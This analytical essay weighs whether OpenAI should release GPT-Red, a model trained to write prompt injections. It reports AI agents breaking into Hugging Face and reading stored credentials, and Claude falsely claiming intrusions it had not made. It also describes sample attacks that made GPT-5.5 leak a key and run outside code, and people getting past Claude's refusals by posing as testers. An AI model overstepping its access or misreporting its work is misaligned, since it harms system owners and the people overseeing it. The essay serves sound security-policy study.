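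Three people complained to the constitutional court (BVerfG): a manager at a security company, a Linux user, and a professor who let students download scanners from his website. The professor knew that a few students had misused them. In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court dismissed the complaints because the law didn't cover what the three were doing. Under the ruling, the law doesn't cover a program just because it is suitable for crime, however suitable it is. Its developer must have meant it for crime, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. The manager's company also collected real malware from dubious forums. The court allowed this too, because the company used the malware to test systems with their owners' consent.

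The ruling protects many testers, but it makes permission very important, and permission can be hard to get. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Informatics Society, cites a study in which more than half of the product managers contacted about security testing never replied. A single product may also contain parts from many manufacturers, who would all have to agree. Petersen and colleagues want Germany to punish the criminal use of a tool, not its creation or distribution. They point to Portugal, which gives less weight to permission and exempts well-meaning hackers who do no damage, seek no profit and promptly report what they find.

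Germany's justice ministry drafted a reform to separate security research from crime (BMJ, 2024). According to heise online's *CCC*, the minister saw no need to change section 202c itself, because he thought ethical hackers would lack the required criminal intent once the related sections had changed. Parliament never passed the draft. The ministry has since said it is considering how to proceed, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. Section 202c was still in force in August 2026.

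Export control is another approach. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 2013, after reports that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data or makes a program follow instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied mainly to systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and to the technology for developing it.

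Researchers objected that the rules would also cover their work. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to explain it to that company. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. In 2017 the members exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording on operating intrusion software to "command and control". The revision made it easier to share findings across borders while keeping controls on tools.

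### Would these rules cover a model that writes prompt injections?

The first difficulty in applying the Budapest Convention is deciding whether a prompt injection is one of its listed crimes. If a stranger's email makes Mara's assistant delete her files, that looks like interference with data. If the email makes the assistant send out her calendar, the stranger has obtained private data without logging in, and the assistant was authorized to open the inbox. Countries may also require that the offender breach a security measure, and it is unclear whether training a model to ignore instructions from strangers counts as one. Jailbreaks fit the listed crimes even less well, since a user who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice usually has a right to use the chatbot. A tool that wrote only jailbreaks would probably fall outside Article 6.

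GPT-Red would probably be exempt anyway, because OpenAI built it to attack its own models and make them more resistant, which is authorised testing. The same reasoning applies under section 202c, and publishing the model wouldn't by itself change why OpenAI made it. Someone who retrained a copy to steal from people's inboxes and advertised it to criminals would be in a very different legal position, even if the two models were equally good at attacking. These laws therefore give OpenAI little reason to withhold GPT-Red, though they don't determine whether withholding it is wise.

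The Wassenaar wording comes closer, because it covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software and doesn't depend on criminal intent. A prompt injection does make a program follow outside instructions, but the members were thinking of code that a computer executes, and an email in plain English may not count as software. The arrangement also generally exempts software in the public domain. If GPT-Red did fall under the controls, OpenAI might need a licence to send it privately to a trusted tester abroad, but not to post it online for everyone. This makes export control a poor guide to which kind of release is more dangerous.

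### A list, a paper and a chatbot

Suppose someone publishes 200 old jailbreaks that no longer work on the leading models. The list is a collection of findings, and developers can use it to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. But people could still use it to attack open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because existing copies stay vulnerable unless their owners install a fix.

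Some models, though, can often be misused without a jailbreak. In September 2026 Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts on six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave usable help with an attack for 44% of the prompts, while the two best closed models did so for under 1%. An old list of jailbreaks adds little against the most permissive models and probably fails against the best, so it is most likely to help an attacker with the models in between.

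A paper without code looks safer than a program, and neither Article 6 nor section 202c would normally treat it as a tool. How much it helps an attacker depends on what the attacker still has to supply. Oathout and colleagues measure a chatbot's help to attackers in the same way. Someone who reads the GPT-Red paper still needs a strong model, thousands of training scenarios and an enormous amount of computing. AutoRISE was far cheaper to run, and a reader could ask a coding agent to build something similar from a good description. For such cheap methods, publishing the details but withholding the code may delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

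A general chatbot that attacks well when asked is the hardest case. GPT-5.5 is an ordinary product, yet its attacks at least matched the human ones in OpenAI's test. Unlike GPT-Red, it can refuse to write attacks and remain useful for almost everything else, so its developer can partly separate attack writing from its other uses. But it then also refuses defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore grade the request as well as the reply. If a model provides a working scanner, they rate the problem as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Users can lie about their purpose, and the model can't reliably check.

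GPT-Red was built as an attack tool and GPT-5.5 was not, but both can carry out attacks. GPT-Red is better at it, mainly on harder targets, so a criminal who already has GPT-5.5 would gain only that extra capability from a release of GPT-Red.

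## Whether release would give attackers something they lack

OpenAI's published reason for keeping GPT-Red in-house is a single sentence about keeping its malicious abilities away from hostile people. A full case for withholding the tool needs four premises:

1. The tool would help attackers do harm.
2. Attackers could not soon get its equal elsewhere.
3. The harm would outweigh what defenders would gain from a release.
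4. No arrangement between secrecy and open release would do better.

OpenAI has not laid out the case as four premises. Its sentence covers the first, and one of its researchers has defended the second in an interview. The case fails if any of the four is false. For example, if criminals can already download an equally good tool, keeping GPT-Red secret protects nobody, however dangerous it is.

What matters is therefore *uplift*, meaning what a tool lets an attacker do beyond what they could do without it. Suppose criminals with GPT-Red would steal from 100 offices a month, and criminals with the next best tool would steal from 70. Releasing GPT-Red would cause 30 extra thefts a month until the next best tool caught up. If h₁ is the monthly harm with the tool, h₀ the monthly harm without it, and T the number of months the gap lasts, the extra harm is

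(h₁ − h₀) × T.

Over 12 months that comes to 360 thefts, or about 180 if the gap closes at a steady rate. Nobody knows the real numbers, but there is some evidence about how big the gap is and how fast it is closing.

### Attacks on systems the tool has never seen

GPT-Red's stored attacks also work on some models it didn't train against. If they didn't, a release would do little harm. They did best against some of the earlier GPT-5 models, so a leaked file of attacks would be most dangerous to people who haven't upgraded. There are many of them, because companies often stay with a model they have already tested in their product.

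Some of these models are fairly recent. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's best model when the company made GPT-Red from it. Wallace and colleagues print eight randomly chosen attacks, two of which are shown against GPT-5.5, and both succeed. In one, the model sets up an automated message designed to leak a secret key. In the other, it changes a project's files so that a routine check downloads and runs a stranger's program.

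Someone who had GPT-Red itself wouldn't need stored attacks, because it could write new ones for each target. Its training should help it do this, because it faced many defenders that kept improving. When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a defender that never changed, the attackers became good at beating that defender and worse at beating others. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), also reports that training against a fairly strong model produced attacks that worked better on unfamiliar ones. Those attacks were jailbreaks and the unfamiliar models were small, so the result may not hold for prompt injections against leading products. If it does, the strength of the defenders GPT-Red trained against should also help it attack unfamiliar models.

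Apart from the vending machine, the published results are for OpenAI's own models. How well GPT-Red would do against Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini is unknown. This matters because a release would also put users of those models at risk.

GPT-Red also depends on practising its attacks. A stranger would find it hard to practise on Mara's assistant, because they can't see what it does with their emails and her employer might notice fifty strange ones. But if they know which model the assistant runs on, they can pay for access to the same model and practise on an imitation inbox, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. The company that sells the access might spot the attack drafts and close the account, but with an open-weight model the stranger could practise on their own computers without anyone seeing.

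Releasing the weights would also give attackers much more than a tool for writing prompt injections. GPT-Red is a retrained GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took care to preserve its coding skills. In ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a reported software flaw into a working exploit, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 120 of 898 cases, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI can monitor how customers use GPT-5.5 and ban those who attack people with it, but it could do neither with a downloaded copy of GPT-Red. This may be the strongest reason to think releasing the weights would help attackers, though it has little to do with GPT-Red's particular skill at prompt injection.

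### What attackers have done with released tools

Criminals and spies use free tools that security testers publish. In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, mapped which open-source attack tools had turned up in real malware and in reports of break-ins. Their users ranged from small-time criminals to state-backed teams. These groups favoured code they could drop straight into their own malware, and made less use of tools that took expertise to operate. Criminals also got hold of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool whose seller checked its customers.

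A more recent case involves an AI tool, HexStrike AI, which connects a chatbot to a large collection of hacking programs and lets it run them. Its developer released it in 2025 for security testers. The security company Check Point reported that within hours of the release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix's network equipment. Some claimed to have succeeded, though such claims are unreliable. The discussions are still good evidence that criminals notice new tools quickly.

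GPT-Red would be easier to use than most of the tools Litvak studied, because the user can describe a goal in plain English. But it would be harder to run, because a model made from GPT-5.5 needs the kind of servers that companies rent by the hour. That would deter a casual attacker but not an established ransomware gang.

General-purpose chatbots have already helped in real crimes. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* recounts how hackers got Claude to work for them in 2025 by posing as security testers. Claude did much of the work but sometimes falsely reported that it had entered a system, so people had to check its results. Attackers have the same problem with false successes as testers do. Checking is easier for a thief who uses prompt injections to steal someone's calendar, because the thief can see whether the calendar has arrived.

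There is much less evidence about tools made specifically for attacking AI products, and it would be hard to collect. If a planted email gets Mara's assistant to send out the calendar, her employer may recover the email but can't tell from the text whether a person, a chatbot or PyRIT wrote it. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that criminals don't use these tools.

Attackers of ordinary software already seem to have enough weaknesses to use. They are known to exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, according to a figure from the security firm VulnCheck that Clubic reported in November 2026. A tool that finds more flaws therefore need not cause much more crime. Still, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, and that number would double if the number of recorded flaws doubled and the share held steady.

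The figure may also be a bad guide to AI systems. Many recorded flaws are in obscure programs or can only be used under special conditions. Writing an exploit also takes work that an attacker could put into a better target, but GPT-Red does that work. A few models run a very large number of products, so one good attack can have many victims. Retraining a model seldom removes a weakness as completely as a patch removes a software flaw. These differences suggest that attackers would use a larger share of the weaknesses GPT-Red found, although nobody has measured that share.

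### Building another GPT-Red

OpenAI says GPT-Red would be hard to copy. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers who built it, said that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone else could easily do". The team had worked on it for more than a year, with the computing power of one of the world's richest companies. OpenAI is confident that GPT-Red is stronger than anything an imitator would produce.

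OpenAI has an interest in believing that imitators would struggle to use its method, but this is plausible for most of them. They can read the method but lack the strong model, attack scenarios and computing power it requires.

Anthropic, Google and a few other developers have all of these. A rival could skip most of OpenAI's dead ends and would probably need less than the year OpenAI took. Criminals would benefit if a developer trained a comparable attacker and then published it, but a rival would have the same reasons as OpenAI to keep its attacker in-house.

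Academic researchers often publish their automated red-teaming tools. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the code for an automated jailbreaking tool on GitHub, where anyone can download it. One of the attackers it builds on is Jailbreak-R1, a trained model that its developers had released. These tools write jailbreaks and are no substitute for GPT-Red's attacks on agents that read mail and edit files. But their release shows that a university group that built something closer to GPT-Red might well release it too.

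Bullwinkel and colleagues found that several "uncensored" models, which other people had modified to stop refusing harmful requests, did not automatically attack well. They had to train their attackers to look for a target's weaknesses. They managed this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are small enough for a university laboratory or a well-organised gang. An imitator therefore faces a real barrier, but it is much lower than Choquette-Choo's remark suggests if the imitator will accept a weaker tool.

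Many attackers would gain little from GPT-Red, because it beat an ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly on hard targets, and a thief who wants money can choose easy ones. The newest models have trained against GPT-Red and resist most of its attacks. Its advantage is therefore greatest against products that are too well protected for an ordinary chatbot to break but haven't been trained against GPT-Red. Many products built by other companies may fit that description. The advantage would matter most to a spy who has to get into one particular organisation.

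Other people have found some of what GPT-Red found, including its best-known trick, the use of fake reasoning, so withholding GPT-Red doesn't keep that trick secret.

### General models that already attack well

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The story came out in September.

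*Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) describes how researchers reached OpenAI's private code. OpenAI's community forum was running an old version of an image decoder, with a flaw that the decoder's developers had already fixed. The researchers used a malformed picture to take control of the forum. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them into employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and one of those accounts gave them access to the code. They proposed a harmless change to a text file to prove they had access, stopped there and reported the problem. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours later and paid them $6,500.

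Claude's main contribution was the exploit for the image decoder. An older version, Opus 4.8, had failed to make a reliable one over several sessions. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the new model produced a working exploit in about three hours. People chose the target, found the login mistake, and got around Claude's refusal to write exploits against live systems by presenting the job as a practice exercise. Trent is right that the headlines gave Claude too much credit. Still, the release gave skilled attackers a capability they had lacked earlier that day.

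Expert help is also becoming less necessary. In April, Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) described using a public Claude model to attack one outdated version of Chrome. This took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of a specialist's time. The July campaign targeted several companies' image software and cost under $3,000 in total. The targets differed, so this comparison is rough.

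By December, a general model could carry out a whole break-in alone, at least in a test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public who asked ChatGPT to do the same would have a much harder time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations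 to reassess their defences now.

Neither case involved prompt injection, which is GPT-Red's speciality, so neither shows that a general model can match it there. But a thief who wants Mara's calendar doesn't need to trick the assistant if a general model can break into the server that stores the calendar. As ordinary hacking gets easier, keeping a specialised tool secret prevents fewer thefts, even if the tool remains the best of its kind.

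General models are probably also getting better at prompt injection, which depends on many of the same skills, such as planning, writing code and learning from failed attempts. GPT-5.5 already matched the average human attack without any rehearsal. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-6.2 Astra, with equal access to the target, would show how much of GPT-Red's lead remains.

Most criminals can use the leading models only with their safeguards on. The safeguards didn't stop Hacktron's researchers, or the hackers who posed as testers in 2025, but they do slow attackers down and may expose them. Attackers can avoid the safeguards by using open-weight models with the refusals removed, but these models are weaker. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* gives the results of two small comparisons. In the first, the firm gave five models a working exploit for a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites.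 Two leading models used it to break into a new target, but the three open models failed. The second tested whether models could find 15 real flaws in a web application, and open models were still behind but "closing the gap fast". Hacktron sells AI security testing, so it has some interest in making AI attacks look urgent, though that wouldn't explain why it reported the open models' failures.

Anthropic's decision to restrict an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a loose precedent. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, while GPT-5.5, a competitor's general product, succeeded in 120, about three quarters as many. Restricting Mythos Preview still kept some capability from attackers, but far less than you would infer from its score alone.

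### Stealing it

Someone could still steal a tool that OpenAI refuses to release. They would have to copy the weights, a very large file that the company has good reason to guard closely. Stealing the training code or the attack scenarios would be less useful, but would save an imitator a lot of work.

OpenAI's security has failed before. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* quotes a security specialist who said attackers target AI companies' models as well as their research. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's private code at least ten days after the company announced GPT-Red. They chose not to read the files, and nothing suggests that they saw any of GPT-Red's code. A hostile team with the same access might have looked for it.

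In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. They got into OpenAI's internal systems too, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As far as is known, the agents had no plan to sell anything, but if a company's own software can collect its credentials, the company cannot be sure that an intruder won't.

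Two security incidents at AI companies in October 2026 apparently did not expose model weights. The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In the other incident, researchers at the startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code, according to eSecurity Planet.

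These cases are mildly reassuring about weights, because they suggest that the companies protect their models better than their messages and business records, as they should. The weaker protection of everything else is still rather alarming. These are also only the cases that became public. A state that stole GPT-Red would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and OpenAI might not know that it had happened.

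After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted its agents' access to the internet and added more controls on access to model weights. Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes in *The Defender's Window* how the company uses its own models to look for routes an attacker could take through its systems. These measures lower the risk of theft, but attackers can keep trying for as long as OpenAI has GPT-Red.

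### How long the lead lasts

GPT-Red's lead over what attackers can get ends when any one of several things happens: someone publishes an equal, a general model catches up, or a thief gets away with the weights. Several unlikely events can together be quite likely. Suppose each of the three has a 2% chance of happening in any month, independently of the others. The chance that a particular one happens within a year is 22%, but the chance that at least one does is

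1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%.

The 2% figure is invented, and the three routes are not really independent, since better general models also make it easier to build a copy or break into OpenAI. Still, a secret that can get out in several ways is likely to get out sooner than any one of them alone would suggest.

OpenAI expects competitors to catch up in general hacking ability. In an August statement that appears in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, it warned that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities", but it didn't say how soon. It was describing agents that find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. An open model of that strength would be a good starting point for anyone who wanted to train their own GPT-Red.

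The length of the lead depends on the attacker. A government that can call on a strong AI developer could probably build a comparable tool within a year of reading OpenAI's paper, if it didn't have one already. A criminal who attacks poorly protected products may gain so little from GPT-Red over ordinary models that the lead hardly matters. The lead is longest over skilled criminals who want to attack well-protected products and have to rely on open models. For them, a reasonable guess is that it lasts about a year from July 2026, of which five months have passed, though six months or two years is also plausible.

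A year can be useful if developers use it to make their models more resistant. In July, OpenAI reported that on its hardest test of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Another year allows time for several more rounds of training. But people benefit only when they switch to the newer models. An office that keeps its old assistant will be as easy to attack when the lead runs out as it was at the start.

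The estimate also applies only to the version of GPT-Red that OpenAI described in July. The company plans to train stronger attackers, and each may have its own lead. Withholding the July version could therefore become pointless while the case for withholding its successor is still strong.

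## What defenders and outside checkers lose

Releasing GPT-Red would help defenders as well as attackers. The makers of an email assistant could run it on their own product, train the product on its attacks, and fix the flaws it found before an attacker exploited them. The case for withholding assumes that this gain would be smaller than the harm. OpenAI has published no estimate of either, but older studies have tried to work out when secrecy is beneficial, and there is some evidence on how fast people fix the flaws they find.

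### When secrecy helps

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can study a system will help to improve it. The military says loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) argued that each slogan is right in some settings, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

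| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source | Public domain |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing | Military |

An army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn almost nothing in return. Publishing a flaw in open-source software is different, because attackers may well know about it already and many programmers can help fix it. GPT-Red belongs under "information sharing", since it would be useful to both sides, and that is the hardest case to settle with Swire's model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model "semi-mathematical", because it rates the help to attackers and the help to defenders as high or low, without numbers. When both are high, the model can't show which side gains more.

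Swire also explains why secrecy works badly for many computer systems. Hiding a defence works best against someone who gets one try, but a hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from every failure. Language models can be probed in the same way, since anyone can buy access to GPT-5.6 and test it all day. OpenAI would therefore gain little from hiding the model's weaknesses. But probing GPT-5.6 reveals nothing about GPT-Red's weights, so the argument against obscurity supports openness about models' flaws much more strongly than it supports publishing an attack tool.

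Swire thinks disclosure does the most good when there are many defenders, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. These conditions fit the many businesses that build AI agents, but not the few companies that train the leading models, which OpenAI could contact privately.

### Why AI may differ from ordinary software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator made by OpenAI. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics, borrowing arguments from computer security, said that bad actors would build their own model anyway and that defenders have to study a threat to prepare for it. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and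 published the result to show how easy it was.

Shevlane and Dafoe think such replies often hold for software because software is easy to repair. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. Locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. With nuclear weapons there is hardly any defence to improve, and the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves against them.

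They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which programmers can't patch. For example, criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice by using a synthetic one to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

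This reasoning only partly fits prompt injection. The target is a program, and a company that hosts its own model can update it for every customer at once. Developers can also train models on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes those attacks much more directly useful for defence than a centrifuge design is. But the weakness comes from the way language models process text, so retraining reduces it without removing it. Prompt injection is therefore harder to fix than most software flaws, but easier to fix than the locks.

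### Who goes without the tool

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. They had attackers in mind, but the same is true of defenders. Google and Anthropic can build their own strong red-teaming tools, so they lose relatively little when OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, though they would still learn something from a tool they hadn't designed.

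Smaller developers lose more, especially those that publish their models' weights. Few of them can afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale. Those that publish weights also can't update the copies people have downloaded, so they have more reason than OpenAI to find weaknesses before release. But their users would also be among the first victims of a public GPT-Red, because a thief could practise attacks on a private copy of the same model.

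Most businesses that build agents don't train models. They connect a model to tools, accounts and databases, and each connection may open a gap that the model's developer never tested. Andon Labs learned of the flaws in its vending machine agent because the machine happened to be in OpenAI's office, and a company with a similar agent elsewhere doesn't get that help.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The researchers also got around security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of the dozens reported privately had not yet been fixed. GPT-Red might not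 have found these flaws, because they were in the connecting software and not in a model. A business that tested only its model would have missed them.

OpenAI's own repairs don't fill these gaps, because the resistance that GPT-5.6 gained from GPT-Red's attacks exists only in that model's weights. Everyone who uses an open-source program can install a fix to it, but nobody can install GPT-5.6's resistance in Claude, Gemini or an open-weight model. Every developer has to train its own model on its own supply of attacks. Businesses whose assistants run on GPT-5.6 get the protection without using GPT-Red themselves, but businesses that use another company's model, or an older OpenAI model, don't.

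### How many systems would need fixing first

An example with made-up numbers shows how the gains and losses interact. Attackers try to break into 40 AI systems every month. Without GPT-Red they succeed on 5% of them, or two systems. After a release, they succeed on 50% of the systems whose owners haven't fixed the weaknesses it finds, and on 1% of the systems whose owners have. If owners have fixed a share f of the systems by then, the number of break-ins per month is

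40 × [0.01f + 0.50(1 − f)].

With no systems fixed, there are 20 break-ins a month. With half of them fixed, there are about 10. Even with 36 of the 40 fixed, there are 2.4, which is still more than two. Release reduces the number only if owners have fixed at least 37. In general, the break-even share is

f = (u − p) / (u − r),

where p is the attackers' success rate without the tool, u is their rate with it on unfixed systems, and r is their rate with it on fixed ones. Here that is 0.45 / 0.49, or about 92%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

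| Assumption | Share that owners must fix to break even |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 92% |
| Fixes work perfectly (r = 0%) | 90% |
| Fixes work less well (r = 4%) | 98% |
| Attackers already do well without the tool (p = 20%) | 61% |
| The tool adds little (u = 10%) | 56% |

Perfect fixes barely change the answer, because nearly all the break-ins happen at unfixed systems. It depends much more on how far the tool improves on what attackers already have. As attackers' existing methods get better, p rises and the threshold falls. If p reaches u, release can only help. But if r is higher than p, meaning fixed systems are easier to break with the tool than unfixed ones were without it, no amount of fixing makes a release worthwhile.

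OpenAI's results are a rough substitute for the invented numbers. Human attacks on GPT-5.1 had a 13% success rate and GPT-Red's had 84%, while GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on GPT-5.6 in 3.77% of attempts. These figures give a threshold of 88%. The three rates measure success in different ways, so the threshold is close to 92% partly by luck.

The result can reverse if owners start their repairs late. Suppose they start only on the day of the release and work steadily for six months to finish. Attackers break in about 61 times during those months, compared with 12 times if OpenAI had withheld the tool. Afterwards the release prevents 1.6 break-ins a month, so it takes another 31 months to offset the roughly 49 extra break-ins.

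That calculation assumes that attackers never get an equally good tool elsewhere. If they get one after a year and nobody has fixed anything, secrecy has only postponed the same six bad months. Over a year and a half, secrecy then leads to about 85 break-ins and immediate release to about 66. If owners use the year to fix every system, secrecy leads to 26 at most. The value of a delay therefore depends on whether owners use it to fix their systems, which may be hard when the weaknesses are ones that only GPT-Red can find.

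### How fast people make repairs

The best recent evidence comes from ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, reports flaws to the projects' maintainers and keeps a public ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed in early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. About 4% of the reported flaws had therefore been marked as fixed. In the previous two months the ledger had gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

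The true rate is probably higher. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12%, on its public dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, says the figures differ because VulnCheck counted entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ends its article by advertising its products. Many of the reports were also recent, and some didn't call for a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

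Even 12% is far below 92%. The main obstacle is people's time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of possible flaws at over 29,000, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to understand each report and write the fix. Large companies seem to cope better with their own code. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release.

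Attackers move faster than most of these people. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating agency's finding that flaws attackers are known to use take a median of 87 days to repair. The figures come from different data, and most flaws never attract an attacker, but together they suggest that attackers could start within days of a release and still find half the systems unfixed almost three months later. In the example with 40 systems, that means at least ten break-ins a month, up from two.

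Disclosure doesn't always increase the total number of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a journal article, compared software flaws announced publicly right away with flaws first reported in private. Immediate public disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. According to a London School of Economics blog post, the study used 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. The attacks began sooner after immediate disclosure but also ended sooner, and the total was about the same. They presumably ended sooner because people installed a fix for the flaw. A tool that can look for the next flaw might remain useful to attackers after each fix.

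Keeping a flaw secret is also risky when repairs are slow. Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because it has seen other people rediscover flaws more often and no longer expects one to stay private for months. It will allow more time where a quick fix is impossible, as with critical infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to GPT-Red's findings. If it has found a weakness in other companies' models, other attackers may soon find that weakness too, so withholding the finding protects people for less time than withholding the tool.

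### What changes when the repair is retraining

The 217 fixes can't be turned into a repair rate for AI models, because the work is so different. Thousands of open-source projects each depend on a few busy people, while a few companies with large staffs train most of the leading models. A patch normally removes one flaw, but one round of training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 more resistant to many kinds of attack, including some that were new to it. A maintainer who receives a bug report still has to write the fix, whereas a thousand working attacks give an AI developer much of the material for one.

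Retraining is slower in other ways. OpenAI needed about four months to get from its best earlier production model to GPT-5.6 Sol, longer than the 87 days in Moody's report. The developer also has to check that the new model hasn't become worse at its job or started refusing harmless requests. Customers then have to test it in their products before switching. Some will put that off, and people who downloaded open-weight models may never switch.

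Most businesses that build agents can't retrain the model they use. They can add limits in ordinary code, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment, and they can do that without seeing any of GPT-Red's attacks. The tool would mainly help them find limits they had forgotten to add.

A sudden public release of GPT-Red's weights would probably cause more break-ins than it prevented, at least in the first year. Repairing 92% of systems in advance looks unrealistic because repairs take months and nobody can make the owners do them. This conclusion is weaker for attacks that work only on models few people still use, and it would no longer hold if attackers got an equally good tool elsewhere.

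### Figures that outsiders can't check

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but readers have to take GPT-Red's strength on trust. Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on six tests of direct injection. Five use GPT-Red's attacks, and only one, Tensor Trust, comes from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also ran its own copy of the contest scenarios behind GPT-Red's 84% result. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels and ambiguous rules sometimes keep any model from a perfect score, and outsiders can't judge how large that effect is. Switching to public tests wouldn't help much because, as OpenAI points out, its latest models already get almost perfect scores on the common ones.

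Outsiders can still test the models themselves. Because GPT-5.6 is on sale, Gray Swan could use attacks from its own contests to estimate the model's failure rate at 27% over 15 attempts. But outsiders can't test the claim that GPT-Red is unusually strong, and without that claim the 99.95% figure means little. They can question OpenAI's 13% figure for people because the contest's organisers published their results, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the 84% figure in the same way.

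Shevlane and Dafoe are cautious about publication, but they say outsiders need some view of the research inside laboratories to hold the laboratories accountable for its safety. They leave this benefit out of their framework, which deals only with deliberate misuse. A researcher could therefore accept every number in the example above and still think OpenAI should publish more.

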